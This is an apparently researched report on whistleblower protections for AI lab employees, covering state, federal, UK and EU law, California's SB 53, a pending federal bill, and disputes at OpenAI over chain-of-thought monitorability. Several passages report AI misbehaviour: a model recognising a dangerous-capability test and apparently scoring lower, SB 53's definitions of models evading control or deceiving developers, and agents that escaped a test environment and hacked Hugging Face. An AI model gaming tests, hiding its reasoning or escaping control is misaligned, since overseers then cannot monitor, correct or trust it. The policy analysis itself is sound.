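California has a danger standard for some public employees. As the California Court of Appeal notes, the state's Education Code protects community college staff who report a condition that "may significantly threaten the health or safety of employees or the public", if they do so in good faith and in order to remedy it. A biologist at a community college therefore has a protection that section 1102.5 does not give a biologist at an AI developer.

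A fired employee may also have a claim under judge-made common law if the dismissal violates public policy. California's courts require a legal source for that policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), the California Supreme Court accepted aviation safety regulations as a source because they carried out the purpose of a statute. The policy must also benefit the public, be well established at the time of the dismissal, and be substantial and fundamental, according to *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* in the legal magazine Advocate. An evaluator would have to find a legal provision that addresses the danger she reported. LawAI cautions that even with a lawyer's help, whistleblowers often can't predict whether a common-law claim will succeed.

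Private employees in Illinois and New York are better protected when they report a danger that involves no violation. Illinois requires a good-faith belief that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Section 740 of the New York Labor Law requires a reasonable belief in a similar danger to the public, and it covers former employees and independent contractors.

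A New York employee may report to a supervisor or a public body. Before going to a public body, she must normally try in good faith to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act. If the employer retaliates, she has two years to sue and can seek her job back and lost pay. But a court may order her to pay the employer's legal costs if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

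### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

Federal employment law uses the same phrase in Title 5, Section 2302 of the U.S. Code, which forbids federal officials to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of official power, gross mismanagement or waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Danger is a separate ground, so she does not have to allege a violation.

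Section 2302 covers most positions in executive agencies, with exceptions that include the FBI, the CIA and certain policy-making posts. It does not apply to private AI developers. The federal cases still matter to their employees because state courts may consult those cases when interpreting similar wording, as the California Court of Appeal did in the dean's case.

A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reasonably share it, given the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. A belief can pass this test even if an honest colleague disagrees, since reasonable observers can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

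The leading example is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews many federal employment disputes. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a Washington Post reporter that her force lacked the staff and money to protect the public properly, and the department later fired her. The court had to decide which of her statements the law protected.

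It considered three factors:

- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should receive no protection.
- **Timing.** Harm likely in the immediate or near future weighs much more heavily than harm likely only in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** The court looks at the potential consequences.

A danger's likelihood and timing affect whether it is specific, and its consequences affect whether it is substantial. Employees who succeeded in earlier cases pointed either to harm that had already happened or to detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon.

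One of Chambers' statements easily passed the test. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court found that accidents were a serious danger, that she had identified a cause, and that the harm had already occurred. Her experience in public safety helped show that her belief was reasonable.

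The court did not protect another of Chambers's statements, also reported in the Post, that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year. Chambers argued that this was part of her overall warning, because a lack of money caused the staff shortages that created the danger. But she conceded that the figure revealed no danger by itself, and the court upheld the charge that she had improperly disclosed budget deliberations. An employee who gives a warning can lose protection for other confidential details she includes with it.

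She did not win the whole case, even with the successful statement. The court upheld three of the charges against her and asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to reconsider the penalty. The department could still win if it showed by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without her protected statements.

A whistleblower's claim can fail because the danger they reported is too uncertain. Nicole Cueto alleged that her employer fired her about two weeks after she complained that a visibly ill manager was working close to colleagues without a mask. The New York Supreme Court dismissed her claim under the state's whistleblower law in 2025 because the danger to public health was too speculative. The judge distinguished an earlier case in which a higher court accepted a complaint about an unmasked visitor to a workplace.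 The conduct was similar, but the earlier case arose early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before vaccines were available, when the threat from infection was much greater and easier to demonstrate.

### Policy disagreements

Chambers was also criticising a decision about her agency's budget, and the Board at first treated her warnings as a policy dispute. It held that criticism of a policy was protected only if the policy's legitimacy was "not debatable among reasonable people". That test came from a case in which an Air Force employee alleged gross mismanagement, rather than danger, objecting that the standards in an education programme were too rigid and burdensome.

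In 2008 the Federal Circuit rejected the Board's use of the test for warnings about public safety. Under that test, a warning about danger would have to be beyond reasonable debate, so an employer could defeat nearly any warning by finding one sensible expert who disagreed.

Section 2302(a)(2)(D) of the U.S. Code now makes this distinction in its definition of a "disclosure". It excludes communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority, unless the employee reasonably believes that she is disclosing evidence of a violation, another listed wrong, or a substantial and specific danger. If a doctor at a federal hospital says the government should spend less on new equipment and more on nurses, the exclusion applies because she is expressing a policy opinion. But if she says one ward has so few nurses that patients are missing essential medication, she can claim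 protection even though the staffing level was a lawful choice.

Two cases that the Federal Circuit cites resemble disputes about AI safety thresholds. In the first, a designer of military body armour complained that real anti-personnel mines greatly exceeded the threat level his superiors had told him to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armour could be killed or terribly injured. The Board held that the law protected his complaint, which was about the specification itself, because armour that met it could still be dangerous.

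The other case concerned an agency that transported nuclear weapons. An employee objected to a proposal to hand safety management to people without appropriate education and experience. The court held that her detailed allegations were enough for the Board to hear her case, even though the change was only a proposal. It did not decide whether she would win, but the ruling shows that an employee doesn't necessarily have to wait for an accident.

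### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law protects warnings of danger without using the words "substantial" or "specific". Under section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed matters. The Act lists danger to someone's health or safety separately from breach of a legal obligation, so a worker can rely on danger alone. It covers past and present danger, as well as cases where someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered". Danger to one person can be enough, whereas the New York Supreme Court notes that courts have generally read New York's standard to require danger to the public at large.

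The protection covers workers at private companies, but they must use one of the routes that the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added to the earlier Act. For example, they can report to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* explains that the regulator can receive protected disclosures but does not enforce whistleblowers' rights.

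The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also applies to private employers, but it is closer to the illegality model. It protects reports of "breaches" in listed areas of EU law, such as product safety and public health. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. The directive may therefore protect someone who reports a company for exploiting a loophole. But she still has to identify a rule whose purpose the company is defeating, so reporting a danger is not enough on its own. Member states can give broader protection, which may explain why OpenAI's policy lists endangering health and safety as reportable wrongdoing in Ireland but not across the EU.

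### The evaluator's case under each law

The evaluator believes her employer's model scored 41% on a test of dangerous biology because it recognised the test. The table shows what would decide her case if she worked in each place. The federal standard is applied as if a government agency had built the model and employed her.

| Law | Does it cover private developers? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
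| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | She has no reasonable cause to believe the release is illegal, so she has no protection |
| Illinois | Yes | Whether she believes in good faith that the release poses a substantial and specific danger |
| New York | Yes | Whether her evidence makes the danger more than speculative |
| US federal employment law | No | Whether the harm is likely enough and near enough |
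| United Kingdom | Yes | Whether she reasonably believes the release is likely to endanger someone |
| EU directive | Yes | Whether the release defeats the purpose of an EU rule in a listed area |

The federal factors weigh against her if she relies on her 3% estimate. That estimate implies about the same expected toll as a hazard certain to kill two people next month, but the certain hazard is far more specific, because the Federal Circuit judges specificity by likelihood and timing. A danger must be both substantial and specific, so under a strict reading the scale of a possible attack would not make up for its low probability. A judge might be more flexible, because the court described these considerations as factors to guide the inquiry and set no minimum probability. Timing is also debatable, since the release may be days away but an attack could come much later.

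Her argument would be stronger if, like the body armour designer, she compared the protection with the threat. The developer has chosen safeguards suitable for a model that scores 41%, and she believes this model is considerably more capable. But she is inferring a hidden ability from transcripts, whereas the designer could point to real mines. She could strengthen her case by repeating the test without the clues that let the model recognise it. A much higher score would make the danger less speculative, and a score above 50% might also trigger the framework's requirement for extra safeguards. Releasing the model without them would then breach company policy, though that alone would not bring her within section 1102.5.

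In Britain, she could argue that releasing the model is likely to endanger people even if an attack is unlikely. The word "endangered" helps her case, since people can be in danger without coming to harm. Her employer could reply that a 3% chance is too small to make anyone "likely" to be endangered. She should disclose the transcripts as well as her estimate, because the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a disclosure of information that tends to show the danger.

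## What AI laws and bills protect

California's general whistleblower statute does not protect the evaluator, because she can't point to a broken law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, partly closes that gap by adding sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. These sections protect certain employees of frontier developers who warn of a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a rule. A company is a frontier developer if it passes the law's computing threshold, and a large one if it also passes the revenue threshold. A bill in the U.S. Congress would protect many more people and would not require the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths, but it has not become law.

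### How large the danger must be in California

Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces in full, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing certain information, or to use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either a violation of SB 53's requirements, such as the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, or that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

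The reference to catastrophic risk does most of the narrowing. Section 1107, also on FindLaw, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

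- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

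These conditions can exclude serious dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times. No single incident would kill enough people, so an employee might have no catastrophic risk to report. The conditions also exclude any cyberattack directed by a person, however large. LawAI adds that, under the law, a risk of 49 deaths seems too small to raise with the government. Serious injuries count towards the total, so a real disaster with 49 deaths would probably qualify, but the threshold still gives more weight to the size of the harm than to its likelihood. An employee who was certain that a release would kill 40 people and injure nobody else would have no protection under this clause, but one who saw a modest chance of 60 deaths might.

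In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) expects companies to contest each of these qualifications in court, which would make cases slow and expensive. She also objects to the exclusion for federal activity, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada harmed people's health even though they were lawful.

An earlier version of SB 53, from March 2025, used the term "critical risk" and had a higher casualty threshold but fewer conditions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyses that version.

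| | Bill in March 2025 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Any employee | Covered employees |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | Any serious enough to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
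| Link to the harm | The developer's work will result in it | The developer's work will materially contribute to it |

The last change helps employees because it would be hard to show that a model alone will cause the deaths when a terrorist who uses it also needs materials, skill and luck. The change to cyberattacks hurts employees because someone who feared that criminals would use a model to shut down hospitals could have reported that risk under the earlier text, but may not be able to report it as a catastrophic risk under the law.

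### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 protects an employee's report of danger only if the employee is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident occurs when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing injury or property loss; when a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm; when the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

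The definition describes the employee's job, so an employee can qualify before anything has gone wrong. For example, an engineer who protects model weights can qualify even if nobody has ever tried to steal them. This answers one of Luskin's criticisms of the definition, that concerns should not have to result in such dramatic events before an employee can report them.

Her complaint that the definition is narrow is more convincing. LawAI thinks the definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety. It could be read broadly enough to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, though it might cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. The courts may have to decide which reading is right, and an employee may have to choose whether to speak before they do.

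The definition generally excludes contractors, although developers often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming. It also generally excludes people at independent organisations that test a developer's models. Ganz and Koch say in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protections for these organisations at the last minute. A confidentiality agreement can therefore stop an outside evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board.

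An employee who isn't covered can still report a breach of SB 53, because section 1102.5 protects all employees who report violations of law. LawAI lists several breaches she might report. The developer may have made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to follow its framework, or released a model without the required transparency report. It may also have failed to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if none of this has happened, she has only her own judgment that there is a risk, and reporting that judgment isn't protected.

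Several arguments support the narrow scope. LawAI concedes that employees responsible for these risks are likely to be the best judges of them, so their reports should be better informed. The state also has few people who can assess such reports. Ganz and Koch wrote that California's government had barely any AI expertise, though the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring a specialist. A small team could easily miss a serious warning among hundreds of complaints about ordinary product faults. SB 53 also overrides confidentiality agreements, so companies have a reasonable interest in limiting who can use it.

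These arguments support requiring that the danger be grave more than they support limiting who may report it. The engineer who built a biology test may know better than anyone on the safety team why its scores are too low. The reasonable cause requirement already excludes uninformed reports, regardless of the employee's job title.

### Where the report goes

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can't count on protection if she goes to a journalist, even when harm is imminent. LawAI and Luskin both doubt whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports but is not one of the listed recipients for danger reports.

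She can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, officials must keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential during the initial review. The rule does not require this afterwards. LawAI overlooks this rule when it says that the law requires no confidentiality in external channels.

A covered employee may be fully protected when she warns of danger from permitted conduct, but it is less clear that any official could stop the danger. The Attorney General refers hotline calls to the appropriate authority, but LawAI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks. It also found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their conduct.

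Ganz and Koch think SB 53 puts too much of the burden of disclosing dangers on employees. Developers must report an assessment of catastrophic risk, but they don't have to describe specific dangers or update the assessment when they discover a new one. Ganz and Koch suggest that the Office of Emergency Services could require more detailed assessments, so that companies would have to disclose such dangers themselves.

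### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it.

These duties are firmer than the one in OpenAI's policy, which requires the company to notify an employee when a safety review ends but sets no deadline. But SB 53 sets no standard for the investigation and does not require a company to delay a release while one is under way. A report could also take three months to reach the directors, and the company may have released the model by then.

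An employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation, so an honest hunch can be enough. Section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, which requires facts that would lead a sensible person to the same conclusion.

The lower standard makes sense for internal reports, which place little burden on the company and may uncover a problem early. But as LawAI explains, an employee who meets only that standard has no claim under section 1107.1 if the company works out who she is and punishes her. The law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify her, and this is easier if the channel is restricted to covered employees, because fewer people could have made the report.

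A second mismatch may concern who receives the report. Section 1107.1 protects internal disclosures to someone with authority over the employee or to another covered employee who can investigate. A compliance officer who runs the hotline may not fit either description. A court would probably be reluctant to deny protection to people who used a channel that the law requires, but the text is unclear on this point.

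An employee who suffers retaliation must show that her protected report was a contributing factor. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can temporarily block the retaliation once there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees.

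Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. LawAI reads the law as giving whistleblowers the Labor Code's existing remedies, including damages, and section 1107.1 does make its remedies additional to those in other state laws. But LawAI considers the official penalties meagre. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can bring fines of up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $10,000 fine is 0.002% of that revenue.

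### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have less need for a special rule for AI employees, because their general whistleblower statutes already protect warnings of a substantial and specific danger, without requiring a risk to more than 50 people. Both states also have frontier safety laws, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which give employees more violations to report. For example, once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, an employee who reasonably believes that her company has violated it can use section 740 of the New York Labor Law without having to show danger.

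In September 2026 the New York Attorney General asked for reports of dangerous conduct at AI companies. Her request cannot extend the protection that section 740 provides or waive its usual requirement to notify a supervisor first. Reporting to her would be riskier for an employee in California, because SB 53 does not list other states' officials among the recipients of protected reports.

The EU AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. This protects only reports of violations, but the Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as large-scale risks to public health and safety. An evaluator in Europe could therefore argue that her employer broke the law by failing to mitigate a danger she found. She would need reasonable grounds to believe this, and her employer could answer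 that it assessed the risk and reached a different conclusion.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to protecting employees who report a judgment about risk. Among the signs of a healthy risk culture, it lists not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The workers don't have to allege an infringement. But this is a commitment by the companies that sign the code, and it does not in itself give employees the right to sue.

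Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take concerns to the European AI Office if no expert body in the United States could handle them. The office might understand their warning better, but it is not on SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports either.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill has no casualty threshold and is not limited to frontier developers. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, as well as to a supervisor or a colleague with the power to address the problem.

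They could report three kinds of problem: a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, a violation of federal law connected with AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

LawAI considers the third the bill's most important feature, because it protects warnings from people who can't identify a broken law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer it to SB 53's catastrophic threshold, arguing that courts have never required a substantial and specific danger to be catastrophic before protecting an employee who warns of it. That is correct, though federal courts do discount dangers that are unlikely or remote in time.

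Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They think it would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger exists and that the employer's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so the courts could take years to decide what it means. In the meantime, an employer could point to almost any measure it took, however superficial, and argue that the employee has no protection.

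This slightly overstates the employee's burden. The bill protects reports of conduct that she "reasonably believes" amounts to such a failure, so she could be wrong about the danger or the response and still win. But she would need reasonable grounds for both beliefs, and a company that had held a meeting and written a memo could offer them as evidence that it responded.

The phrase could also leave the earliest warnings unprotected. An employee who tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it is not reporting a failure to respond, because the company has had no chance to respond. Read literally, the clause would protect her only when she complained again. She could argue that the company was already failing to respond by continuing with the release, but she shouldn't have to depend on that argument.

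The drafters may have chosen this wording because powerful technology is often dangerous even when a company handles it well, and the phrase directs attention to what the company did about the danger. Gitau and colleagues accept that it may have been a harmless drafting choice. A law would serve the same purpose better if it protected reports of danger and let the court consider the company's response when deciding whether the employee's fear was reasonable.

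The bill also would not cover people at an independent testing organisation that works with a developer in an unpaid partnership, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a danger is imminent and serious. The bill does not require companies to open an anonymous reporting channel, or require anyone to investigate a warning.

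Its remedies are more explicit than SB 53's. An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, she could generally take the case to a federal court and a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer could not use a contract to make her give up these rights or go to arbitration first.

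### Where the bill stands

Grassley has had trouble getting the bill through the Senate despite its support in both parties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which is responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass the defence bill.

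In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. It did not become law, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. The amendment's prospects were also unsettled at the start of December, when lawmakers were still negotiating what else to add to the defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

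Bills that have not passed expire when a new Congress begins in January, so Grassley may have to reintroduce his. Democrats will then control both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to chair the committee that has held the bill, and that he thinks Congress has been far too slow to deal with AI. That may improve the bill's chances, though Sanders was criticizing the pace of AI legislation generally.

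### Could Congress override the state laws?

A federal law could also displace protections that employees already have. Congress had passed no such law by the start of December 2026. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order can lead to lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money but can't repeal a state statute.

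The more serious threat came from the Great American AI Act, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in the House in June 2026. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, it would override state laws on how developers build AI models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills and moved its rules on severe risks into the FRONTIER Act.

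If developers no longer had to obey SB 53's safety requirements, protecting employees who report breaches of them would have little point. California could argue that the law's other protection, for employees who report danger, would survive because it governs how companies treat employees rather than how they build models. A court might disagree, since that protection applies only to frontier developers and belongs to a law about frontier AI. General statutes such as New York's section 740 look safer because they apply to every industry. Ganz and Koch warned that an earlier proposal to suspend state AI laws would take away insiders' ability to speak up, but this is more plausible for AI-specific protections than for general ones.

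Employees might still have some protection, because the Great American AI Act contained its own whistleblower provisions. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed. Even under Trahan's version, it might be hard to say which whistleblower law is more stringent if one covers more people and the other allows larger damages.

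### Is a 3% chance foreseeable and material?

If the evaluator works for a frontier developer in California, she is very likely a covered employee, because testing a model for dangerous biological capabilities means assessing the risk of a critical safety incident. The attack she fears is also the kind of incident the law covers, since it involves a biological weapon and more than 50 deaths, so the dispute would be about her 3% estimate.

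SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. The developer would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable when its own framework requires a test for it. It is less clear whether a 3% chance is material. In securities cases, American courts often decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. Under that test, a 3% chance of mass killing would surely be material, and perhaps her colleague's 0.3% would be too. A California court wouldn't have to use the same test, but it should hesitate to require a high probability. Such a rule would protect hardly anyone, because a developer will rarely release a model that it thinks will probably contribute to a massacre.

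She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". Under the similar federal standard, a low probability counts against her, and the developer could argue that a 3% chance is speculative even if it is material. She could reply that California's legislature tied this danger to a definition of risk, so it meant to protect warnings about events that will probably not happen. Her argument seems stronger if the test transcripts or other evidence support her estimate. With only an honest suspicion, she can use the anonymous channel but may have no claim if the company retaliates.

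SB 53's exclusion for public information applies only to information available from a source other than a foundation model. The developer could rely on it if the instructions its model gives were also in a library book, but not if they were otherwise available only from rival models. In that case, the developer could still argue that its release would add too little to contribute materially to an attack.

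Under the federal bill she wouldn't need to predict more than 50 deaths, but her 3% figure could still fail the test of a specific danger. Her employer's response would also matter. If managers ignored the transcripts, she could reasonably believe they had failed to respond appropriately. That belief would be much harder to defend if they repeated the test without the clues that let the model recognise it, and the model scored 41% again. She would be wise to put her concern in writing and keep a record of their response. A contractor with the same evidence could use the federal bill but probably not SB 53, and an evaluator at an outside organisation that the developer doesn't pay could use neither.

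## Employees who objected to conduct their company allowed

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to company decisions without claiming that the company broke a rule. The public knows about these disputes because somebody resigned, lost a job or spoke to the press. Such cases can show how a route for raising concerns fails, and occasionally what makes one work, but not how often either happens. Journalists don't hear about it when a researcher privately persuades a colleague to delay a release, or when Compliance quietly gets a test repeated. The public record is also one-sided, because an employee who has lost an argument can describe it freely, while the employer often declines to discuss personnel matters.

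### OpenAI in 2024

According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned after disagreeing for some time with the company's leaders about its priorities. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team was struggling to get computing power although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Leike's complaint was about the direction of the whole company, though the missed promise to his team looks a little like a violation. OpenAI shut the team down that week and said it would integrate its members across the research department. Later in May it announced a Safety and Security Committee, initially led by chief executive Sam Altman, to make recommendations on critical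 safety decisions (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most tasks. A compliance department could not have settled that concern by checking documents. In August he told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what those researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

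Kokotajlo also said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned these terms after Vox reported on them in May 2024. Senator Schatz's office cited Vox's reporting in a letter asking OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and say to whom its whistleblower channels reported. A non-disparagement clause is especially hard on someone whose objection is a judgment about risk. The law may override a contract to protect a person who reports a crime to the authorities, but a former employee who thinks the company is reckless may have no option except public criticism, which the clause forbids.

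Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team, did raise his concerns internally. According to his account, summarised in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithms better against espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He and OpenAI still disagree about whether that document was the real reason for his dismissal.

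Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’* reported that when critics pressed OpenAI about its reporting channels that June, the company pointed to an anonymous hotline and the new committee. Neither would have settled Aschenbrenner's dispute, because his memo had already reached the board and OpenAI said it objected to something else he had shared.

### Reasoning that people can read

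In a similar but larger dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. They had been warning that new model designs could stop people from monitoring how an AI system reasons.

Since 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written notes, called a chain of thought, before answering. Staff can read these notes and may notice that a model is planning something harmful. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators learned much of what they know about the attack from the agents' notes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Nobody has established that the notes fully reflect a model's thinking, but developers have few practical alternatives to reading them.

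A conventional language model passes information forward through its layers once for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can do more reasoning before it writes anything down. A model that goes through 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and it needs less memory. But the reasoning it writes down may be shorter and harder to interpret.

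OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in Astra's system card, the safety report it published with the model. In an independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task with no chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. For example, if the other model succeeded 10% of the time, Astra would succeed about 49% of the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of computation in Astra was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply addresses concerns about Astra better than concerns about future models, which critics, including the three researchers, feared would use much more of this looping.

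The researchers thought developers should not make models harder to monitor while still relying on monitoring for safety. This was a judgment about the risk in how OpenAI designs its models, and it did not depend on OpenAI having broken a rule. OpenAI had openly reported the loss of monitorability that worried them.

### How the researchers raised it

The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which republishes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's reasoning. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, so in 2026 the three were defending a position that senior people at their own company had endorsed.

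In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he circulated it among colleagues and discussed it with one of OpenAI's directors and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

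Korbak was also pressing a concern about METR, which OpenAI had agreed to let investigate the Hugging Face attack. He worried that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and the messaging app Signal.

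Greenblatt now had two connections to OpenAI's safety staff. He was campaigning against a kind of model design, and he was investigating an attack with OpenAI's agreement. A message to him might have been authorised work or an improper discussion of the company's designs, and someone who knew only that it had been sent couldn't tell which.

### The leak investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he said he worried about an industry race towards models that people can't monitor. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight of its agents.

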